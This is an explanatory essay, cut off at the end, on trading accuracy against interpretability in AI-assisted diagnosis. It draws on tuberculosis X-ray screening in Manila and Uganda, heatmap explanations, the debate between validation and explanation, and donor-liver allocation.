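# Accuracy, explainability and human checks in AI-assisted diagnosis and other decisions

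## The decision, the two kinds of model and the two kinds of check

AI-assisted diagnosis uses a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from past cases, to estimate whether a person has a disease. Often a doctor reviews the estimate, or a laboratory runs a further test, before treatment begins. The people who set up such a system have to choose a model, and the candidates can differ in accuracy and in how well a person can understand how they reach their estimates. They also have to choose how the model's output is checked before anyone acts on it. Courts, lenders and emergency services face the same choices, though most of the evidence comes from medicine.

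Tuberculosis screening in Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila, is a good example of the whole chain. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation, sent out a truck with an X-ray machine and screened people aged 15 and over who turned up. Software called CAD4TB read each chest X-ray and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Anyone who scored above a set threshold gave a sputum sample on the spot, and a laboratory tested it with Xpert, which detects the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. The project then contacted people with a positive result for follow-up and treatment. In about a year it screened 14,739 people. The software scored 4,078 of them above the threshold, and the laboratory tested 3,994, of whom 633 (15.8%) were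 positive. Xpert did not detect tuberculosis in the rest, roughly five in six of those tested.

Tondo also had a second check. A radiologist could look at the same film, disagree with a low score and send the person for testing anyway. One staff member thought the project was lucky to have this check.

*Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) notes that the World Health Organization endorses such software for screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. In the survey *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, 14 of the 42 countries that screen with chest X-rays reported using it, and 53 of 56 countries used molecular tests for confirmation.

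### Opaque and interpretable models

An opaque model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained one such model, a chest X-ray classifier, on a public dataset for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). It takes in an image of 320 by 320 pixels, and many layers of arithmetic turn the image into a grid of 10 by 10 squares, with 1,024 numbers in each square. The network averages each of the 1,024 numbers over the grid. To score each of 14 findings, such as fluid around the lung, it multiplies the averages by weights and adds them up. This last step is simple, but the 1,024 numbers have no names, and the layers that produce them have far too many weights for anyone to trace.

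*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" more broadly, to include formulas that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, because people might find a secret formula easy to follow once the company published it, whereas publishing every weight of the X-ray network would not make it any easier to understand.

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can follow. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, gives an example in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Doctors use an equation to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from nine main inputs, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. Shah says the equation only multiplies and adds. A doctor can see which input raised a patient's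 score, and by how much. Short lists of if-then rules and small decision trees are also interpretable. Rudin treats interpretability as a spectrum and thinks its meaning depends on the field, but for data in tables, a model usually counts as interpretable if it has few parts, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

To "follow" a system can mean knowing how it reaches its results in general, or knowing why it reached this result for this patient. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two. Laboratory tests allow only the first, since chemists know the reactions involved but nobody can explain an individual result. The heart-risk equation allows both.

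### Why a heatmap does not make a model interpretable

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. For scans it is usually a heatmap (also called a saliency map), which colours the parts of the image that most affected the score. The simplest procedure is occlusion. In a mammography preprint, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) blurred a window 12.5 mm wide, recorded how far the cancer score dropped, then moved the window 6 mm and repeated the process until it had covered the whole breast. Another common method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one for inputs close to a single case. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that LIME only approximates the original model and may misrepresent its inner workings.

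Even an exact heatmap leaves most of the route dark. For networks built like the X-ray classifier above, the mathematics is short. Give each square (*u*, *v*) of the grid a value *M*, which is the sum of its 1,024 numbers, each multiplied by the weight that the network uses in its final step. Those values are the heatmap. If *z* is the network's score for a finding and *b* is a constant that the network adds at the end, then over the 100 squares

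$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = 100\,(z - b)$$

The heatmap is therefore the score spread out over the grid. Grad-CAM, the version in common use, shows only the squares with positive contributions. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is not an independent measurement of the decision. A doctor who studies it learns how much each square contributed, but not how the earlier layers produced the numbers in that square.

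Rudin makes the same point with two heatmaps of one photograph of a dog. One is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute", yet the two look essentially alike. The heatmaps show which pixels mattered, but not what the network did with them.

Each heatmap also applies to only one image. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* describes the basic kind as a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if parts of that image changed. The gradient is a straight-line approximation around a single patient, so it doesn't provide a rule that applies to other patients.

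A heatmap may also misrepresent what influenced the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets the standard that an explanation should pick out every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. It summarises earlier tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which showed that some heatmap methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters. Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps passed a test of that sort, changing completely when the researchers scrambled the network's final weights. But when they measured how much each map concentrated on the chest, LIME agreed only weakly with the two other methods they tried on the same network. On a set of Stanford X-rays, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the abnormality at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark it.

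Jaheen notes that a map can mark the lesion even when the classifier relies on something else. Jaheen therefore tested reliance directly by filling in the lesion with surrounding tissue and comparing the drop in score with the drop from filling in other patches of the same shape. Rudin argues that some mismatch between an explanation and the model is unavoidable, because an explanation that reproduced the model's calculation perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary.

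### Ten thousand people, two models

This example uses invented numbers to explain the measures of accuracy. A programme screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It can use an opaque model that works on the raw scan, or an interpretable model that adds up points for a few listed findings.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 84% |
| Specificity | 95% | 93% |
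| People with the disease whom the model flags | 92 | 84 |
| People with the disease whom it misses | 8 | 16 |
| Healthy people whom it flags (false alarms) | 495 | 693 |
| Healthy people whom it clears | 9,405 | 9,207 |
| Everyone flagged | 587 | 777 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.7% | 10.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, which is 92 of 100 for the opaque model. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model clears, which is 9,405 of 9,900 for the opaque model. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is 92 of 587 for the opaque model.

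That last figure, which people tend to find shockingly low for a model that is right about 95% of healthy people, is low because healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1. Even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. A model's predictive value therefore depends on the population it is used in. The 15.8% in Tondo is close to the invented 15.7% only by coincidence. The software there used a looser rule, flagging more than a quarter of everyone screened, and tuberculosis was several times more common than one in a hundred.

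Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold as well as the model. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) studied a similar X-ray reader in Uganda that gives scores from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, they estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. At 0.1, the estimates were 89.9% and 83.6%. In the invented example, the opaque model is better on both measures, a difference that changing the threshold alone could not produce. Measurement is needed to show whether real interpretable models have to perform worse like this, and Rudin denies that they generally do.

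All these figures depend on knowing who has the disease. The best available way to find out, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up, is called the reference standard. An invented example can stipulate who has the disease, but Sung and colleagues had to test for it. They screened 52,835 people and, once they had settled on the threshold of 0.1, asked for sputum only from those who scored at or above it. The 83% who scored lower were never tested for tuberculosis with Xpert. The reported sensitivity of 89.9% assumes that one in a thousand of them would have tested positive. If three in a thousand would have, sensitivity falls to 74.5%. A reader who sees a sensitivity figure from a screening programme should therefore first ask what happened to the people the model cleared.

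The reference standard can itself be unreliable. Sung and colleagues call theirs pragmatic because it was a single Xpert test on coughed-up sputum, without a laboratory culture. Of their 382 positives, 81 were "trace" results, the lowest positive grade, whose clinical meaning is uncertain. In *Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis*, patients with trace results in Uganda and South Africa had a repeat Xpert, two cultures and up to three months of further evaluation.

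### New evidence and a second look

A confirmatory test is a further test, using different evidence, for people the model has flagged. In Tondo, the software read X-rays and Xpert tested sputum. The different evidence matters because many conditions besides active tuberculosis cast shadows on an X-ray. In Uganda, people aged 40 and over were almost three times as likely as younger people to have an abnormal X-ray score, though tuberculosis was about equally common in both groups. Sung and colleagues suspect other lung conditions, including old, unrecognised tuberculosis. A sputum test can often distinguish people with these conditions from people with active tuberculosis, even when their X-rays look alike.

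A radiologist who re-reads the film has no such advantage. The radiologist may well interpret the film better than the software, but a second look will not help if the film does not contain the answer. Dense breast tissue, the standard example, appears white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, and can hide them from any reader, human or machine. Something similar may have happened in Copenhagen, where a model analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Hildt reports that the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. Both had only the call to go on, so one would expect their misses to overlap, though nobody has shown that the shared evidence was the cause.

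The two kinds of check differ in whether they gather new evidence, not in whether a person or a machine does them. A doctor who examines the patient or asks about night sweats gathers new evidence. Running a second program on the same scan only re-examines the existing evidence, and so does having a radiologist look at a heatmap, because the heatmap comes from the same scan and the same model weights as the score.

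The table shows which of a model's errors each check could catch at best. Real tests and radiologists also make mistakes.

| The model's error | Confirmatory test for flagged people | Second look at flagged scans | Second look at every scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm; the scan shows a harmless cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False alarm; the scan looks just like disease | Yes | No | No |
| Missed person; the disease is visible on the scan | No | No | Yes |
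| Missed person; the disease is not visible on the scan | No | No | No |

In the invented example, a confirmatory test for flagged people can help correct the opaque model's 495 false alarms but not its 8 missed patients, who never reach the laboratory. A radiologist who reads every scan might find some of the 8. For the bottom row, the programme needs a way to select people for the test that doesn't depend on the scan. In Tondo, for example, anyone with symptoms such as a cough of two weeks or more gave sputum whatever their score.

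### The order of the choices

A sensible designer starts with the action that follows a flag and the harm that each kind of error does. In Tondo, a false alarm led to a sputum test. A miss left someone with untreated tuberculosis, though staff expected to find most such people later if their illness progressed. The designer then asks whether anyone needs an explanation, and for what, since people disagree about whether measured accuracy is enough without one. There is little point in comparing candidate models or setting a threshold before then. The models should be compared on the same people and against the same reference standard. The designer chooses the check after that, first finding out whether any test exists that would bring new evidence. If a person will review the output, the designer must also decide whether that person judges before seeing it (an independent judgement) or sees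 it and then accepts or rejects it (an advisory set-up), and whether an explanation comes with it.

The order is rough, because later steps can constrain earlier ones. The laboratory that served Tondo could take 30 referrals a day from the software, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so at first the team could refer no more than about 35% of them. The team began with a threshold score of 25, found after two weeks that 37.5% were going for testing, and raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later it raised the threshold to 32. The team estimated that this last change would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases it had found at 28 or above. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88.

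## Deciding what an explanation is needed for

People disagree about whether a doctor may act on an opaque model's output without knowing why the model produced it, even when the hospital has tested the model on its own patients and found it accurate. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) distinguishes two positions. On the validation view, the doctor may use the output if the model has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the explanation view, the doctor also needs a post-hoc explanation of why the model gave this output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question from a six-year period and found neither a consensus nor a trend.

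People want explanations for several purposes, but both positions treat "using the output" as a single act. A radiologist may want to know whether the model flagged a scan by mistake, a patient may be deciding whether to agree to surgery, and an engineer may want to know why the model does badly on films from one clinic. An explanation that helps the engineer may be useless to the patient. For some of these purposes, something other than an explanation works as well or better.

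### Five jobs for an explanation

| Job | What could do it instead | What that leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Catching an error in this case | A confirmatory test | Cases that nobody tests, and decisions for which no test exists |
| Choosing a treatment | Trials of treatments for the confirmed disease | Cases where the model itself recommends the treatment |
| Letting the patient decide or object | Plain information about what the model does, what data it uses and how often it is wrong | Objections to the reasoning in one person's case |
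| Assigning responsibility | Records of who chose, tested and used the model | Judging whether the doctor was right to rely on this output |
| Finding and repairing faults in the model | Validation in each new setting, with errors counted by group | Faults that the validation data share, and knowing what to change |

Validation cannot show whether a particular output is wrong, because it only gives an error rate over many patients. In Tondo, a sputum test was needed to show which of the flagged people were likely to have tuberculosis. Where no such test exists, an explanation might help, though a heatmap is a poor candidate. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that a heatmap only shows clinicians where to look, and Holm reports that doctors are likely to assume it marks whatever they would have looked for themselves, so it confirms their own reading. Comparing the patient with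 the people in the model's training data, as Blackman and Veerapen suggest, can sometimes help more. A doctor who knows that few of those people were over 80 has a reason to doubt the output for a man of 85.

Once a test has confirmed a disease, the doctor chooses a treatment based on the evidence about that disease, so how the model first detected it no longer matters. The lack of an explanation becomes a problem when the model recommends the treatment. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, in which an opaque model ranks the options for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the model did well in validation, but not why this operation should be better for her than the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation is not enough where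 doctor and patient should decide together, though it may be enough elsewhere.

Blackman and Veerapen answer cases like this with a dilemma. Either the doctor has other knowledge on which to base a treatment plan, and can use it to explain the plan, or she has none, and could not judge the model's explanation anyway. But a doctor may know enough to recognise a bad reason without knowing enough to choose a treatment alone. For example, if a repeat test showed that the woman did not carry a certain gene variant, the doctor would want to know if the model had put the operation first because of that variant.

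For a patient's consent, plain information about the model is probably enough. Grote prefers it to explanations tailored to patients, because he thinks interpreting visualisations and statistical summaries would burden patients too much. Blackman and Veerapen note that patients already accept diagnoses of idiopathic illness, which has no known cause, and diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who has ruled out the alternatives can list the tests that did so. She knows the grounds for her diagnosis even if she doesn't know the cause of the illness, whereas an opaque model doesn't give her the grounds for its diagnosis.

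Objecting to a decision is harder than consenting to one. Someone who thinks the records were wrong or incomplete only needs to know what data went in, but someone who accepts the data and disputes the reasoning needs to know the reasoning. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) sees no good alternative to an explanation in the second case.

When a mistake has harmed someone, investigators need to know who chose the model, who tested it and who could have overruled it, all of which ordinary records can show. Babic, Gerke and colleagues think a post-hoc explanation could even hinder the investigation, because it only approximates the calculation that led to the mistake (*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, 2021). But records do not settle whether the doctor was right to rely on the output. Holm argues that doctors who must answer for a judgement need to understand the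 evidence behind it.

Post-hoc explanations are probably most useful for finding faults in models. Grote describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of models that seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately on chest X-rays. Many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote thinks heatmaps can expose glaring cases like these. Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations compulsory but accept that they may help researchers generate hypotheses. Validation at another hospital might well have shown that such models did worse there, but not why.

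Validation would miss some faults too. A well-known example in Blackman and Veerapen's review is a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Hospitals had been giving patients with asthma aggressive intensive care, so they did better. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the model's predictions, but using them to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. The philosopher Alex John London replies that the model had correctly learned the risk of death under standard care, and that with fuller data on treatment even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. He may be right, but somebody first had to notice that the model was predicting the wrong risk for that decision, and they could not have learned this from its accuracy score.

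### The case that validation is enough

London is the best-known defender of the validation view, which he set out in a 2019 essay. Others have since added to it, and the combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that nobody can explain, provided there is good evidence that they work.
2. The evidence is what justifies them. In general, a reliable procedure justifies people in relying on its results.
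3. An opaque model can have evidence of this kind.
4. A post-hoc explanation adds nothing dependable to that evidence.
5. Insisting on models that people can understand may cost accuracy, and patients would bear the cost.

London gives the examples of aspirin and lithium, as *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. He also thinks that a less accurate model carries risks to patients. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that other benefits make up for those risks, which leaves room for a simpler model that can be shown to have such benefits.

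Durán and Jongsma (2021) make the general claim about reliability in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* and call their position computational reliabilism. On their view, a doctor is justified in trusting a model's recommended dose of chemotherapy if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Grote lists four kinds of support that they ask for: verification and validation, tests of whether the results hold up when conditions vary, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Buijsman illustrates the last with software that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

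Grote complains that nobody has turned these four conditions into definite procedures and thresholds for medical models. He also finds the formal definition weak. It requires a reliable model to be right more often than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a very poor predecessor would count as reliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. For example, a patient may have good reasons to refuse chemotherapy even if the dose is correct for the tumour.

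Krishnan (2020), as summarised by Buijsman, rejects three reasons for demanding interpretability. If the purpose is to justify believing the output, the model's reliability is enough. If it is to prevent discrimination, auditors can compare outcomes across groups and correct a bias without understanding the model. If it is to help a person who disagrees with the model, it is enough to know which features the model used. Buijsman doubts this last claim, because showing people how much each feature counted has made little or no difference in experiments.

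Babic and colleagues doubt the value of post-hoc explanations, which they warn may give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation for almost the same image, which would give any doctor reason to distrust it. Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. When they wrote, most AI-based devices had reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a trial. This is a problem for the validation view, because although an opaque model can have evidence as good as a drug's, most of those in use did not need such evidence to reach the market.

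Blackman and Veerapen also give a mathematical reason why requiring an understandable model can reduce accuracy. Models that people can understand are a subset of all models, so the best possible understandable model cannot be more accurate than the best possible model overall. A hospital, however, chooses among the few models that someone has built, and Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular understandable model may be more accurate than a particular opaque one.

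### What a drug trial shows that an accuracy score does not

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to receive a drug or a comparison treatment. Chance makes the two groups alike on average in age, severity of disease and everything else that could affect the result. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely reason. To get an accuracy score, researchers only run a model on cases with known answers and count how often it is right. Nobody receives different care, so the score cannot show that anyone benefits. A model might find more small cancers, for example, without saving any lives, because those cancers would never have caused harm or because doctors ignored the model's flags.

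The counterpart of aspirin is therefore a model that researchers have tested in a trial, with real doctors responding to it, against care without the model. London seems to accept this. On Grote's reading, London wants models to meet the same standards as other medical interventions, preferably through randomised trials, and looks at how patients fare as well as at predictive performance. People misuse his comparison when they cite it to defend a model that has only an accuracy score.

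Even a good trial may be less informative about a model than about a drug. Researchers often claim that a drug's average effect holds in ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups, though philosophers dispute how far this is true. A model can do worse at another hospital in the same city if staff there use different cameras, label data differently or see different patients. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, many photographs could not be graded because the lighting was poor.

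Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the training data and testing, which an explanation would not solve, because a model with a plausible explanation can still be wrong. They are right about the Thai hospital, where a local trial run would have revealed the lighting problem without an explanation of the model's reasoning. The difference between models and drugs is a good argument for testing a model in each new place, but it gives little support to the explanation view. London's comparison still supports the modest claim that not knowing how something works is not in itself a reason to refuse it.

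### Accurate models and poor decisions

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate system may not help patients if doctors reject its output. They cite research on algorithmic aversion, in which people keep rejecting a system's output even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and where the system seems opaque. A less accurate model could therefore help more patients than a more accurate one if doctors are more willing to follow it.

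The invented screening programme of 10,000 people shows how this could happen. The opaque model flagged 92 of the 100 people with the disease, and the interpretable model flagged 84. If doctors acted on 80% of the opaque model's correct flags and 95% of the interpretable model's, about 74 sick people would go on to a test with the opaque model and 80 with the interpretable one. At that 95% rate, the opaque model would lose its advantage once doctors acted on fewer than about 87% of its correct flags. The result depends on these rates, and Hatherley and colleagues give no figures for them. A programme can also avoid the problem by not leaving the decision to a doctor. In Tondo, crossing the threshold was enough to send someone for a sputum test, so no doctor could disregard the flag at that point.

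Buijsman adds evidence that people can rely on a model too little or too much. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a model that was right 86% of the time. They scored 55.5% without the model and 53.9% with it, because when they disagreed with it they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters a model to help them assess job candidates. The recruiters whose model was 85% accurate did worse than those whose model was 75% accurate, and put in less effort.

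These are good reasons not to judge the quality of decisions by a model's accuracy. They are weaker reasons for requiring explanations, since neither experiment showed that the lack of one was the cause. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanations have not helped much in experiments, and blames this on methods that fail to make the models understandable. He also argues that, in the long run, organisations improve by correcting their mistakes, which is harder when nobody knows why a mistake happened. But he acknowledges that people can sometimes guess the cause without examining the model's inner workings, as they could from the shape and colour when Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light. Even when engineers understand a fault, they can often do little except retrain the model on different data, so he allows that hopes of targeted repairs may be partly wishful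 thinking.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Other arguments for explanation do not depend on better results. According to Buijsman, Vredenburgh (2022) argues from a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules they live under so they can plan, and to know why a decision went against them so they can challenge a mistake or an injustice. Vaassen argues similarly from personal autonomy. Lazar argues from democratic legitimacy, because AI systems create and intensify power over the people they assess. On these accounts, a person who receives no reasons has grounds for complaint even if the decision was correct.

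One answer, a version of which Buijsman himself has proposed, is to publish plain information about the system, such as its aims, performance, biases and human oversight. This gives people grounds for opposing the system as a whole, but he thinks it does too little for someone who wants to challenge a single decision. Blackman and Veerapen say instead that defenders of explainability often confuse an opaque model with an automated decision. If a person makes the decision and treats the model as one input, the patient can ask that person for reasons and appeal against them. This works only if the person has reasons of their own, because an official who simply followed the score can cite nothing else.

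Buijsman's own proposal starts from this difficulty. He argues that the final decision must have an explanation, but the model need not. An organisation can use an opaque model as long as the people who decide can justify the decision without referring to it. He gives three examples:

- A sepsis tool suggests possible diagnoses and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctors then explain their diagnosis by the results of those tests.
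- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and a flag from either sends the case on for further examination. The eventual diagnosis does not depend on the AI system.
- A health insurer's software pays high-scoring claims automatically. An employee assesses every other claim without AI assistance, so anyone whose claim fails can hear why from the person who rejected it.

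In each example, the opaque step remains unexplained, but a later decision rests on other grounds. If the software alone flags a mammogram, nobody can tell the woman why, though her doctors can give reasons for any diagnosis that follows. The sepsis tool influences which tests the doctors run, and their explanation may not mention a test that it never suggested. For most patients this seems a reasonable trade-off, because doctors can explain the decision that matters most to them.

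Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results overall, after allowing for misplaced reliance and uncorrected mistakes, the argument from outcomes provides no reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain. He doubts that an opaque system will easily achieve this where people must either follow the output or actively disagree with it. Whether one has done so is an empirical question, and if it has, the only remaining arguments for the explainable system are those about what people are owed.

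### A diagnosis with a later test

Even if the X-ray software in Tondo gave staff only a score, the sputum test would still catch most false alarms. Explanations could have helped find missed cases only if they had also come with low scores and somebody had studied more than 10,000 of them. Staff could tell a person with a high score that about one in six such people tested positive and that a sputum sample would help find out whether they had the disease. Treatment depended on the laboratory result, so anyone who doubted the diagnosis could question that result or ask for another test without having to dispute the score.

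Responsibility was also fairly clear, since the team chose the threshold and knew what it expected to gain and lose by raising it. Each laboratory result shows whether one flag was right, so patterns of faults in the model emerge over time. Sung and colleagues could therefore spot the surplus of abnormal scores among older people in Uganda without any explanation of the software. Laboratory results for flagged people don't reveal mistakes among people with low scores, so finding those mistakes requires further tests on a sample of that group.

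The decision to treat meets Buijsman's condition because the sputum result explains it. Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about software that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms. They think that understanding an opaque model matters less if it is more accurate at this task.

### A liver with no later test

Allocating donated livers is very different. *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of doing it. Most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a score called MELD, which combines the patient's creatinine, bilirubin and a measure of blood clotting. The United Kingdom uses the Transplant Benefit System, which takes 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor and directs each liver to the person in whom it should last longest. It is harder to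 follow than MELD, but people can still work out how much each fact counts. Researchers have also trained neural networks to match donors and recipients. Rueda and colleagues report that these are more accurate than the linear models, but that people cannot work out how much each fact counted.

Suppose the network ranks one patient above another for a liver, and the second dies on the waiting list. The first patient's survival would help to test the network's prediction for that patient, but it would not show what would have happened if the liver had gone to the other one. Even if doctors knew both outcomes, they would still have to decide whether a liver should go to the sickest patient or to the one who would gain most from it, and no test can settle that question.

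The substitutes for an explanation are therefore much less useful here. Staff can repeat the blood tests, but they cannot check the ranking against new evidence. Plain information about the system describes the policy but doesn't explain the ranking to the patient who loses out. Records can identify who adopted the network, but not whether this patient was passed over for a good reason. With MELD, by contrast, the patient's doctor can recalculate the score and show which measurement made the difference.

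Faults are also harder to find. Developers can leave out a patient's occupation or place of residence, but Rueda and colleagues warn that a combination of clinical facts may reintroduce the same information. Krishnan would compare outcomes across groups. That could reveal that people from poorer districts receive fewer livers, but further work would have to establish whether medical differences explain the disparity.

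Buijsman's solution does not transfer easily either. A committee could make the final choice, but it would have no independent reasons to give if it followed the network's ranking, and it would lose much of the network's accuracy if it ranked the patients by its own rule. An opaque model could still help with other steps. Rueda and colleagues mention using one to give doctors more confidence in livers of marginal quality.

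Babic and colleagues have doubts about explanations but make an exception for this kind of decision. If predictions of kidney damage determined who got one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the outset and might accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of fair procedure. Rueda and colleagues think the answer depends on scarcity. If there are three livers and no more than three compatible candidates, every candidate can receive one, and accuracy may matter more. When some patients will be refused, they want much more caution about using an opaque model.

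The public may not agree. Rueda and colleagues cite research by Nussberger and colleagues in which people tended to give up interpretability for accuracy in decisions about scarce medical treatment. Most members of two citizens' juries made the same choice for kidney transplants, although they preferred explanations in other areas, such as criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues point out that majorities do not settle what the refused patient is owed, but the people in these studies were reasonably concerned about accuracy. A less accurate rule also harms the patients who would have lived longer if the livers had gone to the best matches, and these patients are no easier to identify than the victims of a hidden bias.

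An interpretable rule is still the better starting point for deciding who is refused a liver, because those who lose out can check it and argue with it, and nothing that happens later can do that for them. But the preference should not be absolute. If a trial had shown that a neural network would save many more years of life than the best interpretable rule, insisting on a right to see the calculation would mean losing those extra years.

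## Measuring what the interpretable model costs in accuracy

Requiring an interpretable model reduces accuracy for some tasks but not others. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off as the case where none of the accurate models for a task is interpretable, and calls the accuracy that people then give up the "price" of interpretability. To measure that loss, a hospital has to build a good interpretable model, run it and the opaque model on the same patients, and compare the results.

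### Making the comparison fair

Comparisons often favour the opaque model because nobody put much work into the other one. Rudin criticises a diagram from DARPA, the American military research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. No data lie behind the diagram, and its axes have no units. She asks whether it would be fair to pit CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, against a deep network from 2018. CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer methods search directly for the best small model. CORELS, for example, builds a list of if-then rules by minimising

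$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, the list gains another rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The designer therefore chooses how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list, and should try several values of λ before concluding that interpretable models do badly.

Both models then need to be tested on patients whose records were not used to build either one, and both teams need to have prepared the data in the same way. *XNNTab* (2025), which presents an interpretable neural network for tabular data, takes some of the scores for competing models from the papers that introduced them, and notes that those models were trained differently. A one-point gap between such scores may come from the training procedure.

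The result also needs a margin of error, which depends on whether the two models miss the same people. In the invented screening programme, the opaque model found 92 of the 100 people with the disease and the interpretable model found 84. If the interpretable model missed the same 8 people as the opaque one, and 8 more, the usual 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity would run from about 3 to 13 percentage points. If the two models missed entirely different people, it would run from 1.5 points in the interpretable model's favour to 17.5 points in the opaque model's, so there might be no real difference. The programme screened 10,000 people, but sensitivity is calculated only from the 100 who have the disease. With 1,000 sick people, even the wider interval would shrink to about 5 to 11 points.

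A comparison on a fixed dataset can miss what people learn while building a model. Rudin's team tried to predict electrical failures in New York from old cable records and dispatchers' typed notes. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Rudin concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy. But the team could also have trained an opaque model on the corrected data, so the example supports building an interpretable model more than it supports using one for the final predictions.

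### Why the cost can be zero

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her explanation starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) traces the effect to noise. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model can predict every outcome. A complicated model trained on such data picks up chance patterns and does worse on new patients. Analysts therefore turn to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. If the group of good models is large enough, it probably includes some that a person can follow. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) add that people can choose a model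 from this group for other qualities, such as fairness, without losing performance.

Rudin states that the argument depends on two conditions: outcomes must be noisy, and simple functions must be able to approximate the complicated ones. Even when both hold, having many good models makes a simple one likely, not certain.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show why the cost can be positive, zero or negative. They don't define interpretability. They only suppose that someone can sort the available models into interpretable ones and others, and that the learning algorithm must pick from the first group. Let *R*\* be the lowest error rate that any model in a group could achieve on new cases, and let *E* be the extra error of the model that the algorithm actually picks, having seen limited data. Then

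$$\text{cost} = \left(R^*_{\text{interpretable}} - R^*_{\text{all}}\right) + \left(E_{\text{interpretable}} - E_{\text{all}}\right)$$

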